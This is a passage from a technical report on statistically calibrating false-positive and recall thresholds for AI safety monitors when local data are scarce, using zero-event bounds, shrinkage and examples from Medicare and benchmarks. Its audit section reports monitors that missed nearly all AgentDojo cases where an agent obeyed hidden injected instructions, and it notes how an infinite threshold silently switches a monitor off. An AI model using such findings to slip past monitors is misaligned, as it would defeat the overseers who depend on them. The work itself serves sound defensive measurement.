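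Central calibration sets are much larger. The 10,000 messages in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* are enough to estimate a 1% rate with a margin of error of about 20% of that rate. At lower rates, even very large samples give imprecise estimates. Berlin tested a calibration method on 139,315 legitimate credit-card transactions. At a threshold meant to flag 0.01% of them, it flagged 13, or 0.0093%. That was close to the target, but the 95% interval ran from 0.0050% to 0.0160%.

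Comparing two deployments takes more data than measuring one. Kaur calculates that detecting the difference between rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 cases in each group. That figure comes from tests of harmful model outputs, but the same arithmetic applies to false alarms.

Measuring recall takes fewer cases because recall is a large percentage, but every case must be harmful. Anglin gives a figure of about 140 harmful cases for measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points, and about 40 for measuring it to within 10 points. If 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 140,000 randomly chosen sessions to find 140 harmful ones, and about 40,000 to find 40.

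### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A small sample often contains none of the events that matter most, such as harmful sessions or missed attacks. The observed rate is then zero, and so is the standard error calculated from it, which is wrong for a sample of ten.

If the true rate is p, a sample of n independent cases contains no events with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing an empty sample is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this is approximately

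3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons when an operation has had no serious complications so far, but only for samples of more than 30. The exact formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives for small medical trials, works for samples of any size. Kaur applied it to AI tests and found that after 520 prompts with no harmful output, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%.

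The provider already has its local cases and wants to know what rate they can rule out. The algebra is the same as for certifying a threshold, where the provider chose a rate and worked out how many cases it needed.

For the new customer's 300 benign sessions, the rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of harmful traffic, which is ten times the rate assumed in the example. People can still easily mistake a clean record for evidence of safety.

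The earlier upper bound of 1.6%, from 192 replies without an alarm, depends on the replies being independent. If they came from 24 templates, and replies from the same template always had the same outcome, the bound would be 12%.

The rule also gives a lower bound on recall, because each harmful case the monitor catches counts as one without a miss. Suppose the provider later finds four harmful sessions at this customer and the monitor caught all four, for an observed recall of 100%. The upper bound on the share of misses is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%, so the lower bound on recall is 47%. The approximation 3/n would put the upper bound on misses at 75%, which shows why Eypasch and colleagues restrict it to larger samples.

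| Harmful cases, all caught | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single miss raises the number of cases needed for 90% from 29 to 46. The cases must also come from separate attacks. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probing prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, because the prompts depend on one another. If a single attacker was behind all four harmful sessions, they could count as little more than one case, and the lower bound would fall towards 5%.

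### An audit of four monitoring tasks

In an audit, Gao applied these rules to real monitors on four tasks: recognising high-stakes requests, predicting whether a model will refuse a request, predicting whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in its data, and predicting whether a web agent will fail its task. Gao set thresholds for false-positive rates of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence, and counted independent requests, cases or task templates instead of single scored steps.

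| Task and monitor | Benign calibration cases | AUROC | False-positive rate at 5% setting | Target cases caught at 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, text and activations | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% |
| Refusals, text and activations | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% |
| Hidden instructions, activations at last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5% |
| Hidden instructions, average activations | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% |
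| Web tasks, activations | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The 0% for hidden instructions comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool results that contain an attacker's instruction. Gao ran each case ten times and checked whether the monitor raised an alarm on any attempt in which the agent obeyed. The agent obeyed at least once in 38 cases, and the monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of them. By the zero-event formula, its true detection rate at that setting is at most about 8%.

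AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a strict false-positive limit depends only on the highest scores. With 100 benign calibration cases, the 5% threshold had to be set at the second-highest score. Each case's score was the maximum over its safe attempts, which raised the threshold further. The AUROC of 0.922 also compares single attempts, so it measures an easier task than the one the threshold was used for. At the 10% setting, the same monitor caught 4 of the 38.

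Having enough calibration cases did not guarantee the intended false-positive rate either. On AgentDojo, the threshold for Gao's main activation monitor was certified at a 10% false-positive rate, but the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). The monitor that combined activations with text raised them in 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. The sample-size rules depend on future traffic resembling the calibration sample, and these test cases evidently did not.

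The web task failed earlier because it had only 23 independent benign templates, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% threshold or the 59 needed for 5%. The lowest rate that 23 templates could have certified is about 12%. The test runs alone contained 2,237 scored steps, so the shortage was easy to miss.

The audit had 38 cases with an obeyed instruction, fewer than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set for drawing conclusions about detection. The result for the monitor that caught none came from a secondary analysis, and the AgentDojo test used one agent model and one type of attack. Ten attempts per case is also a stress test rather than ordinary use. The results don't show that probes are useless, since adding activations to a text monitor raised detection on high-stakes requests from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting.

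### Why too little data must mean the default threshold

When no observed score could serve as a certified threshold, Gao's procedure set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raised an alarm and its false-positive rate was 0%. Gao calls this "mechanical abstention" and does not count it as a success. Setting an infinite threshold is a sensible way to record insufficient data in a research audit, but in a live system it would switch the monitor off.

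A program that checks only the false-positive rate would accept the infinite threshold, since its rate is 0%, and the customer would be pleased too. Smaller samples require higher thresholds for the same certificate, and the infinite threshold is the extreme case. The table shows thresholds that certify a 5% false-positive rate with 95% confidence, and the recall they would give in the bell-curve example.

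| Benign cases | Position of the threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about the 464th highest score | 4.6% | 75% |
| 300 | 9th highest | 3.0% | 68% |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 2.0% | 61% |
| 59 | highest | 1.7% | 59% |
| Fewer than 59 | infinity | 0% | 0% |

Demanding more confidence about false alarms therefore makes a monitor flag fewer cases, and a customer with little data would get the least protection. Caution in safety work normally means more protection when there is little data.

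When local data cannot support a threshold, the provider should keep the global default. The default may not suit the customer, but it has a measured recall on a central test set, and any finite threshold catches at least as much harm as an infinite one, which never raises an alarm. The calibration software should report "no local threshold" as a distinct result that leaves the default unchanged, and should never pass infinity to the live monitor as a number.

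When a customer has too few cases, the provider can review more sessions or combine the small sample with evidence from other deployments, which reduces the number of local cases it needs. Tong and colleagues note that it can also accept a higher false-positive rate or less confidence. For example, 100 independent benign sessions are too few to certify a false-positive rate of 1%, but enough to certify 3%. Either way, the provider should check how much harm the new threshold would miss before using it.

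## Weighing the local estimate against the global one

The provider has two figures for the new customer's false-positive rate: 3% from the customer's own 300 sessions and 1% from its other deployments. Shrinkage combines them in a weighted average:

combined estimate = w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × pooled estimate.

The local weight w ranges from 0, where the provider ignores the customer's own sessions, to 1, where it uses only those sessions. The best value depends on how noisy the local estimate is and how much deployments really differ. For this customer it is 0.6, which gives a combined estimate of 2.2%.

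### Deriving the local weight

The direct estimate is wrong because of sampling noise, and its average squared error is the sampling variance, V. The pooled estimate is wrong because a deployment differs from the average, and its average squared error is the between-deployment variance, A. If the two errors are unrelated, the combined estimate has an average squared error of

w²V + (1 − w)²A.

A larger w increases the first term and reduces the second. The sum is smallest where its slope, 2wV − 2(1 − w)A, equals zero, which gives

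w = A / (A + V).

The average squared error at that weight is wV, which is smaller than both V and A. Datta and Ghosh show that, if A is known, no other linear and unbiased combination has a smaller average squared error. Their proof doesn't require the rates to follow a bell curve.

In the example, the false-positive rates of the 40 deployments have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so A is 0.7², or 0.49. At a typical rate of 1%, an estimate from 300 sessions has a sampling variance of 1% × 99% / 300, which is 0.33 in the same units. The local weight is therefore 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.33), or 0.6. The typical error is 0.70 points for the pooled estimate, 0.57 for the direct estimate and 0.44 for the combined one.

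The weight doesn't have to be exact. If the provider used 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, the typical error would rise only from 0.44 to 0.48 points, because the error changes slowly near its minimum.

Calculating V from the customer's own observed rate is a more serious mistake. A customer with no alarms in 50 sessions would then have a sampling variance of 0 × 1 / 50 = 0 and a local weight of 1, so the provider would conclude that the customer's true rate is exactly 0%. The new customer, with nine alarms, would get a weight of only 0.34. Low counts would get more weight than high ones, making the estimates too low on average. Survey statisticians avoid this by smoothing the sampling variances across areas. Fay and Herriot, for example, calculated each village's variance from its population rather than from the incomes in its sample.

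### Replacing the average with a prediction

As in the Fay–Herriot model, the pooled estimate can be a regression prediction for each deployment instead of one average for all of them. A is then the variance the regression leaves unexplained, and the formula for the weight stays the same.

Fay and Herriot worked with the logarithm of income, for which the sampling variance, V, was about 9 divided by the population. Rao and Molina give the example of a village of 200 people, where V is 0.045. If A is also 0.045, the local weight is one half, and the combined estimate is as precise as a direct estimate from a village of 400.

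Better predictions reduce A, which lowers the local weight. In Illinois, the estimate of A was 0.036 when the regression used only county income, and 0.017 when it also used tax returns and housing values. The local weight for a village of 200 people would fall from 0.44 to 0.27.

A provider could use a regression to predict false-positive rates from a customer's industry, session length or agent tools, though the predictions would be only as reliable as the pooled data behind them. Suppose the regression predicts 2.5% for security firms, with an unexplained standard deviation of 0.5 points. The new customer's local weight would drop to 0.24, but its estimated rate would rise to 2.6% because the pooled estimate is now closer to the customer's own figure.

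### Alarm rates and prior sample size

The weighting formula works for any kind of measurement, but alarm counts allow a simpler version. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues, 2026) applies this version to animal tests of whether a chemical causes cancer. Some untreated animals develop tumours anyway, and researchers estimate this background rate from the current study's small control group and the control groups of earlier studies. Untreated animals with tumours correspond to benign sessions that raise an alarm.

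Their model has two layers. The true rate varies from group to group according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Within each group, the number of events follows the binomial distribution, as with repeated tosses of a biased coin. The beta distribution has

mean = a / (a + b), variance = ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1)).

If a new group has y events among n cases, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters a + y and b + n − y. Its mean is (a + y) / (a + b + n), which is a weighted average of the group's own rate y/n and the prior mean, with a local weight of

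w = n / (n + a + b).

This equals A / (A + V) when V is the sampling variance averaged over all deployments. The sum a + b is the prior sample size, the number of local cases that the pooled evidence is worth. For a mean rate m,

a + b = m(1 − m) / A − 1.

With a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, the prior's weight is 0.0099 / 0.000049 − 1, or about 200 sessions. The prior is therefore Beta(2, 198), and the provider can treat the other deployments as 200 extra sessions with two alarms.

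The new customer's nine alarms in 300 sessions bring the totals to 11 alarms in 500 sessions, or 2.2%. The combined estimate has a 95% interval of 1.1% to 3.7%, compared with 1.4% to 5.6% for the direct estimate.

Another customer with no alarms in 50 sessions would have a local weight of 50 / 250, or 0.2, and an estimate of 2 / 250, or 0.8%. The direct estimate of 0% has little effect because a customer with a true rate of 1% would have no alarms in 50 sessions about 60% of the time.

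These results depend heavily on how much deployments differ. The next table repeats the calculation with half and double the standard deviation.

| Standard deviation between deployments | Prior sample size | 9 alarms in 300: local weight | Estimate | 0 alarms in 50: local weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 points | 807 | 0.27 | 1.5% | 0.06 | 0.9% |
| 0.7 points | 200 | 0.60 | 2.2% | 0.20 | 0.8% |
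| 1.4 points | 50 | 0.86 | 2.7% | 0.50 | 0.5% |

If deployments are nearly alike, an unusual sample is probably bad luck. If they differ widely, it probably reflects a real difference.

The n in the formula should be the effective sample size. If the 300 sessions came from 30 users and provided only as much information as 158 independent sessions, the local weight would be 0.44 and the estimate would be 1.9%.

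The same arithmetic applies to recall, with n counting harmful sessions. The new customer has none, so the estimate stays at the pooled 90%. If recall varied between deployments with a standard deviation of 5 points, the pooled evidence would carry as much weight as 35 local harmful sessions, and catching four out of four at this customer would raise the estimate only to 91%. A provider can seldom check the 5-point figure, because doing so requires harmful sessions from many deployments.

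### Estimating the between-deployment variance

The example assumed a standard deviation of 0.7 points. In practice the provider has to estimate it, and can't do so from the new customer's sample alone. Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026) prove this for a single count in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*, where they show that no finite a and b make the observed count most probable. For nine alarms in 300, the probability of that count keeps rising as a + b grows towards infinity with the prior's mean held at 3%. In the limit, the prior repeats the direct estimate with unlimited confidence.

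The information has to come from the spread of rates across many deployments. Observed rates vary for two reasons, real differences and sampling noise, so the provider can subtract the noise:

A = variance of the observed rates − average sampling variance.

Suppose reviewers have judged 300 benign sessions at each of the 40 deployments, and the observed false-positive rates have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which is a variance of 0.81. Sampling noise accounts for 0.33 of that variance. The remaining 0.48 comes from differences between the deployments' true rates, which therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

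Forty deployments give only a rough estimate of A. If the true value were 0.49, estimates between about 0.2 and 0.8 would be common. The two ends of that range correspond to prior sample sizes of about 490 and 120, and would put the new customer's estimate at 1.8% and 2.4%, respectively. More sessions per deployment help up to a point, but even knowing all 40 rates exactly would leave considerable uncertainty about how much rates vary across the population of deployments.

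### When the estimate is zero

Subtraction can give a negative number if the observed rates are closer together than noise alone would normally make them. A variance can't be negative, so analysts replace a negative result with zero. With only 50 reviewed sessions at each of the 40 deployments, this would happen roughly a quarter of the time, even if the true standard deviation were 0.7 points.

More elaborate methods have the same problem. *Corrected Empirical Bayes Confidence Region in a Multivariate Fay-Herriot Model* (2018) notes that maximum likelihood, which picks the variance that makes the data most probable, can also give an estimate of exactly zero. In the census work, Rao and Molina report estimates of 0.000 for Iowa and Nebraska when the regression used all the available predictors.

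If A is zero, every local weight is also zero. The new customer's estimate would then be 1%, even if reviewers found 900 false alarms in 30,000 sessions. The formula wV would also put the estimate's error at zero. A provider that accepted this result would conclude that all its customers were identical, when it had too little data to tell them apart.

Grouping similar deployments makes a variance estimate of zero more likely. *Small Area Estimation under Spatial Regimes* (2026) describes this problem in estimates of farming figures, where an algorithm sorts areas into clusters. The more alike the areas in a cluster are, the more often the estimated variance within it falls to zero. The paper's remedy is to multiply the likelihood by the variance before maximizing. The product is zero when the variance is zero, so the maximum must occur at a positive variance, and with enough areas the estimate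 still approaches the true value. *Estimation of finite population proportions for small areas* (2023) shows that a similar adjustment also works for yes-or-no outcomes, which include alarms.

A correction can also start from the subtraction formula. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) replaces its raw result with an approximation to the Bayesian estimate that assumes all possible values of the variance are equally likely beforehand.

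### What a full Bayesian treatment changes

Statisticians call empirical Bayes a plug-in method because it puts a single estimate of A into the formula. Hierarchical Bayes gives A its own prior and averages the results over A's plausible values. Because some of those values are above zero, the local weight is never exactly zero.

Menssen and colleagues do this by converting each group's rate to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an event, and assuming that the log-odds follow a bell curve. They put separate priors on the curve's centre and width. They then use a computer to draw thousands of plausible rates for a new group, and approximate these draws with a mixture of beta distributions. Updating each part of the mixture with local data still requires only addition.

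The plug-in and Bayesian approaches can disagree sharply when there are few areas. Datta and Ghosh estimated family incomes in 15 US states, treating the sampling variance as equal in all of them. The plug-in estimate of A was about 162,000, and the Bayesian estimate was about 1,736,000. The resulting local weight is about 0.07 with the plug-in method and 0.37 with the Bayesian one.

The income estimates differed by only a few percent because the direct and pooled figures were close. The choice of weight would matter more for alarm rates. If a customer's own rate is 3% and the pooled rate is 1%, a local weight of 0.07 gives an estimate of 1.1%, and a weight of 0.37 gives 1.7%.

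### The 2026 dispute over plug-in methods

*An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) argues that statisticians should stop using the plug-in shortcut by default. Its main objection is that the shortcut uses the data twice, once to choose the prior and again to update it. Because the calculation ignores the uncertainty in the chosen prior, its intervals are too narrow. The answer also depends on how the prior was estimated, so two analysts with the same data and model can reach different results. Analysts used to accept these flaws because the full calculation was slow, but Polson and colleagues say that modern software has made it fast.

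In *IMS Medallion Lecture Preview David Blei* (2026), the statistician David Blei describes empirical Bayes as a way to improve many estimates at once "by learning from the experience of others", and proposes extending it to spatial data, simulations and studies of cause and effect. Han (2026), in *Empirical Bayes in Action, and How Pretraining/Transformer Solves It*, lists strong performance in practice and procedures that often need no tuning among the advantages of empirical Bayes. *Bayesian Empirical Bayes* (2025), by Blei and colleagues, cites a proof that, under certain conditions, plug-in and hierarchical methods approach the truth at comparable rates as data accumulate.

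The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Polson and colleagues accept that the plug-in answer is close to the full Bayesian one when there are many groups. Their example is William DuMouchel's method for finding side effects that doctors report unusually often for a particular drug. It compares thousands of combinations of drugs and side effects, which determine the prior so precisely that the full calculation gives nearly the same answers. But they warn that the plug-in intervals can be badly wrong when there are few groups and the data are noisy.

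A provider with 40 deployments lies between these cases. Uncertainty about A moves the new customer's estimate between about 1.8% and 2.4%, while the plug-in standard error is 0.66 percentage points. Including that uncertainty would widen the margin of error by roughly a tenth, so the simple plug-in method is adequate here. With eight deployments, the plug-in estimate of A would often be zero, so the full calculation would be much safer.

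The analyst must still use judgement to choose a prior for A in the full calculation. Datta and Ghosh show that some common priors don't produce a valid answer. Polson and colleagues acknowledge that some statisticians still use plug-in estimates because this prior is hard to specify. When there are few deployments, a provider should try several reasonable priors and see whether the customer's estimate changes much.

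### A test on language-model benchmarks

No published test has applied these formulas to the false alarms of a live safety monitor, but Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) used them in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* to estimate how accurately language models answer questions on narrow topics. A benchmark with thousands of questions may have only ten on a given topic.

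The researchers tested four small models on multiple-choice benchmarks. They drew a sample of questions from each benchmark and made three estimates of every model's accuracy on every topic. The first, the direct estimate, used only the questions on that topic. The second was a regression prediction based on the topic's text, the model's confidence and its results elsewhere. The third combined the two with the weight A / (A + V), and set A to zero if subtraction made it negative. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full benchmark.

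The combined estimate's mean squared error was, on average, about 30% lower than the direct estimate's and 20% lower than the regression's. A 30% cut in squared error reduces the typical error by about 16%. A separate run used the same number of questions for every topic.

| Questions per topic | Squared error of regression, relative to direct | Squared error of combined estimate, relative to direct |
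|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

With 50 questions, the regression alone was much worse than the direct estimate, but the combined estimate was still better than either. The formula had shifted weight to the local data as they accumulated.

The combined estimates were not always more accurate than the direct ones. On the BIG-bench tasks that require written answers, the direct estimates had a squared error of 0.0010 and the combined ones 0.0016. The regression's error there was much larger, at 0.0195, and giving it even a small weight made the combined estimates worse.

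The combined estimates had 95% intervals about 20% narrower than the direct ones, but some of these contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time, though in most cases more than 90%. Fogliato and colleagues also note that the intervals are designed to have 95% coverage only on average across all topics, so coverage for a particular topic may be lower. They warn against relying on the intervals to test claims about individual groups, which is what a provider would be doing when deciding about one customer.

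With the new customer's 300 sessions and local weight of 0.6, the combined estimate is more accurate than the direct one, on average over repeated samples, if the customer's true rate is between about 0.3% and 3%. Under the Beta(2, 198) prior, about five in six deployments have true rates in that range. For the rest, shrinkage makes the estimate less accurate on average. If a customer's true rate were 5%, for example, the combined estimate would average 3.4%.

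Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, developed a related method that can estimate false-positive rates for medical risk models. They model the full distribution of scores in each group of patients, sharing information between similar groups, and calculate the rate from the fitted distribution. In tests on simulated heart-risk data and real hospital readmissions, this was more accurate than direct estimates for small groups. With this method, a monitor's provider could learn from sessions that came close to the threshold as well as from alarms. However, a 1% false-positive rate depends on the extreme end of the distribution, where a model can easily fit badly. Miller and colleagues recommend checking the fit on held-out data and returning to direct estimates if no model passes.

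### Calibrating 1,394 raters

The second test adjusted a score scale for each person, which is closer to local calibration. Developers often train AI systems with a reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate an answer. People use rating scales differently, so one person's 60 may be another's 80. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a separate conversion of the reward model's score for each of 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Each conversion has a slope, which stretches or compresses the score, and an offset, which moves it up or down. Raj then shrank each slope and offset towards the average.

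| Conversion from score to rating | Typical error on held-out ratings | Change from pooled |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled conversion for everyone | 25.52 points | – |
| Separate conversions, no shrinkage | 23.73 points | −7.02% |
| Separate conversions with shrinkage | 23.33 points | −8.58% |

Most of the gain came from treating people separately, and shrinkage added a little more. Each person had given between 6 and 144 ratings, so many of the individual fits were already good. Most of the remaining error is also randomness in single ratings, which no conversion can remove. The method still reduced the error when Raj calibrated on earlier ratings and tested on later ones, although the gain fell to 7.55%. It also reduced the error by 9.66% on a separate set of ratings of how harmful content was.

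Shrinkage mattered more when Raj limited the number of ratings per person. Unshrunk conversions needed 20 ratings to match the pooled one, while shrunk conversions beat it from five. At around three ratings, even the shrunk conversions did worse than the pooled one. In theory, the best weight never does worse on average than ignoring the local data, so the calculated weight was probably wrong because three ratings are too few to show how noisy a person's slope and offset are. Raj recommends using the pooled conversion until a person has given five ratings.

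Shrinkage helped 71.9% of people and hurt 28.1%. It pulls the estimates for people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, so someone with unusual views and little data loses most of what made their ratings distinctive. Raj recommends a separate check on such people when rare, extreme cases matter to a decision. For a safety monitor, the equivalent of such a person would be a new customer with unusual work.

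### Why five ratings are not five sessions

A provider might be tempted to adopt the five-rating rule and start local calibration after five sessions. The prior sample size shows why that would fail. For a measurement on a continuous scale, it is the variance of a single observation divided by the variance between people or deployments. In Raj's data, single ratings had a standard deviation of 23.5 points around the pooled conversion, and people's offsets had a variance of 115.7. The pooled evidence about an offset is therefore worth

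23.5² / 115.7 ≈ 4.8 ratings.

After five ratings, a person's own data should already get about half the weight. For false alarms at a 1% rate, the pooled evidence counts as much as 200 local sessions, so five local sessions should get a weight of 5 / 205, or about 0.02.

Every rating from 0 to 100 gives some information about where a person's scale lies, but a session gives only a yes or a no. At a 1% false-positive rate, five benign sessions contain no alarm about 95% of the time. If one of the five does raise an alarm, the direct estimate rises to 20%, while the combined estimate rises only to 1.5%.

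Raj's own results show that a formula for continuous ratings can be badly wrong on coarser data. A formula based on bell curves predicted the gain from shrinkage to within 0.2 percentage points on four collections of ratings. On a fifth, where people chose from a five-point scale, it predicted a gain of 18.0%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj suggests that data like these need a different model, such as the beta-binomial.

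No single number of sessions works everywhere, even for alarm rates. Suppose the standard deviation between deployments is always 70% of the mean rate, as in the example. The pooled evidence then counts as much as about 17 of a customer's sessions when the mean false-positive rate is 10%, about 200 when it is 1%, and about 2,000 when it is 0.1%. A provider with a threshold strict enough for a 0.1% rate would therefore have to review about 2,000 of a customer's sessions before giving the customer's own rate half the weight.

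## Choosing which deployments to borrow from

Shrinkage moves a customer's estimate towards the average of a pool of deployments, so the result depends on which deployments are in the pool. In the example, the provider moved the new customer's rate from 3% towards 1% because its other 40 deployments averaged 1%. If the new customer is a security firm and the other 40 are shops and schools, the provider had reason to expect a rate above 1% before reviewing any sessions.

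Shrinking towards a common average makes sense when the deployments are exchangeable. This means that, before seeing their data, the provider has no reason to expect one to have a higher rate than another. Formally, shuffling the deployments' names doesn't change the joint probability the provider assigns to their true rates, so the provider considers "A has 0.5% and B has 2%" exactly as likely as the reverse. Exchangeable deployments can still have very different rates. The security firm isn't exchangeable with the shops because anyone could guess that its rate is higher.

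Li (2025), in *Learning Across Experiments and Time*, gives a formula for the cost of a badly chosen pool. Let d be the distance between the pool's average and the average for deployments of the customer's own kind. The combined estimate then has an average squared error of

w²V + (1 − w)²(A + d²),

where w is the local weight, V the sampling variance and A the variance among deployments of that kind. Suppose security firms average 5%, with the same spread of 0.7 percentage points as the other deployments. With 300 sessions and a local weight of 0.6, the typical error is 0.8 points if the provider shrinks towards other security firms and 1.8 points if it shrinks towards the general average of 1%. The customer's own figure, with no shrinkage at all, has a typical error of 1.3 points.

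### Medicare's small hospitals

The best-documented failure of this kind comes from Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people. Its Hospital Compare website published each hospital's death rate for heart-attack patients, though many hospitals treat very few of them. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) points out that a hospital with two heart-attack patients can only record a death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, although its true rate almost certainly lies between 5% and 25%.

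Medicare therefore used shrinkage. Its model adjusted for each patient's age and illnesses and gave each hospital its own effect. Medicare assumed that all these effects came from a single bell curve, so the estimate for a hospital with few patients ended up close to the national average.

But Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that Medicare's model significantly underestimated death rates at small hospitals. Earlier research had linked low patient numbers to higher death rates, so Medicare had reason to expect above-average death rates at these hospitals.

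*Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2017) asks whether the model's near-average rates for small hospitals were "a discovery or an assumption", and concludes that the rates were wrong. The researchers fitted the model to two years of data and tested it on the next six months. The fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart-attack patients treated 1,302 people in those six months. These people were older and sicker than most, so the researchers matched each one to five similar patients at the busiest fifth of hospitals.

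| 30-day death rate | Smallest fifth of hospitals | Similar patients at the busiest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted by Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with patient volume added | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's model predicted about 301 deaths at the small hospitals, but 369 people died. No single hospital's data could have revealed the error, because the 1,302 patients were spread over as many as 747 hospitals, fewer than two each on average.

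The repair in the table's last row changes the value towards which each hospital shrinks. Instead of one national average, the hospital effects have a mean of

γ₀ + γ₁ log(volume + 1),

where volume is the number of heart-attack patients over three years. If volume made no difference, γ₁ would be zero and the model would reduce to Medicare's. George and colleagues estimated it at −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096, so doubling a hospital's volume lowers the odds of death by about 7%. More elaborate versions, which added nursing levels and other features, predicted individual outcomes better overall but were slightly less accurate for the small hospitals as a group.

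*Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings By Focusing On The Association* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in heart-valve surgery. The study used 115,084 operations at 1,166 hospitals and divided deaths by the number expected from the patients' condition, so a ratio of 1 is average.

| Operations at the hospital | Actual ratio for the group | Median estimate, one national target |
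|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 |
| 25–49 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 50–124 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

When the researchers made the target depend on volume, the median estimates no longer differed significantly from the group figures. When they converted both sets of estimates into star ratings, the ratings disagreed for 29% of hospitals with fewer than 25 operations and about 10% of the others. Glance and colleagues conclude that the standard method is adequate for hospitals above Medicare's reporting minimum of 25 cases. That conclusion holds for star ratings, which compare hospitals with one another. But a provider that sets thresholds needs the rate itself, and the estimates for hospitals with 25 to 49 operations were still far too low.

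### Objections to using volume

Medicare had asked Ash and colleagues to review its method. They made it a top priority to evaluate targets that depend on a hospital's characteristics, but they had three reservations about using patient volume. A target for small hospitals would unfairly raise the estimated death rates of the excellent ones. Volume can also be a result of quality, because patients avoid hospitals with bad reputations. And small hospitals may look worse only because the model doesn't fully account for how sick their patients are.

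The committee preferred the number of beds, which doesn't depend on recent results, and also suggested using volume from earlier years. George and colleagues found that bed numbers were also strongly associated with death rates. The complaint from good small hospitals is harder to answer because, as Glance and colleagues acknowledge, a very small hospital has too few patients to show whether it is good.

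A monitor's provider would face similar problems. If the monitor often blocks a customer's sessions, the customer may use the system less, so the customer's session count partly reflects past alarms. Industry or number of employees would be a safer basis for choosing which deployments to borrow from.

Ash and colleagues insist that a hospital's characteristics may improve the estimate of its death rate but must not change the standard for judging it. Similarly, a provider could use a deployment's industry to predict how much harm the monitor misses there, but shouldn't accept more missed harm in an industry because missed harm is common in it.

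### Twenty customers with one harmful session each

An invented case shows how a provider could repeat Medicare's mistake. Suppose it wants to estimate the share of harmful sessions at each customer. Across all its customers the average is 0.1%, and the pooled evidence is worth 2,000 sessions, which gives a prior of Beta(2, 1998). Reviewers judge 200 random sessions at each of 20 small customers and find one harmful session at each. The estimate for each customer is

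(2 + 1) / (2,000 + 200) = 0.14%.

Together, the small customers have 20 harmful sessions in 4,000, or 0.5%. Under the prior, the expected number is four, and the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a million. The small customers evidently have a higher rate than the rest. No single customer's result would show this, because a customer with a true rate of 0.1% would have at least one harmful session in 200 about 18% of the time. If the provider gave the small customers their own prior with a mean of 0.5% and the same weight, Beta(10, 1990), the estimate for each would be 11 / 2,200, or 0.5%.

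The provider can detect this by adding up its predictions for a group. If customer i has nᵢ new sessions and an estimated rate of pᵢ, the predicted number of harmful sessions in the group is

n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … .

If the estimates are right, the actual number of harmful sessions should differ from this total by roughly the square root of the total. For the next 4,000 sessions from the 20 customers, the 0.14% estimates give a total of between five and six, plus or minus two or three. The group's observed rate would give about 20.

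The check works best on new data because the estimates already contain part of the old data. If every customer has the same local weight w, the group's estimated rate is w times its observed rate plus 1 − w times the pooled rate. The remaining gap is therefore

(1 − w) × (observed group rate − pooled rate).

The weight here is 0.09, so 91% of the gap is still visible in the old data. With a weight of 0.6, only 40% would be.

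The provider must also choose the groups before looking at their outcomes. Among 120 ordinary customers with a true rate of 0.1%, about 20 would have exactly one harmful session in 200. If the provider grouped those 20 together because each had a harmful session, the group would fail the check even though nothing was wrong with the prior. A group such as "customers with fewer than 50 employees" is fair because its definition doesn't depend on outcomes.

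Groups also help estimate recall, which single customers can seldom measure. Suppose the monitor caught 12 of a group's 20 harmful sessions. The group's observed recall is 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%, which excludes the pooled figure of 90%. A single customer with one harmful session, which the monitor missed, would give much weaker evidence. If the pooled evidence about recall counts as much as 35 harmful sessions, as in the earlier example, that customer's estimate would fall only from 90% to 87.5%.

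### Covariates, clusters and neighbours

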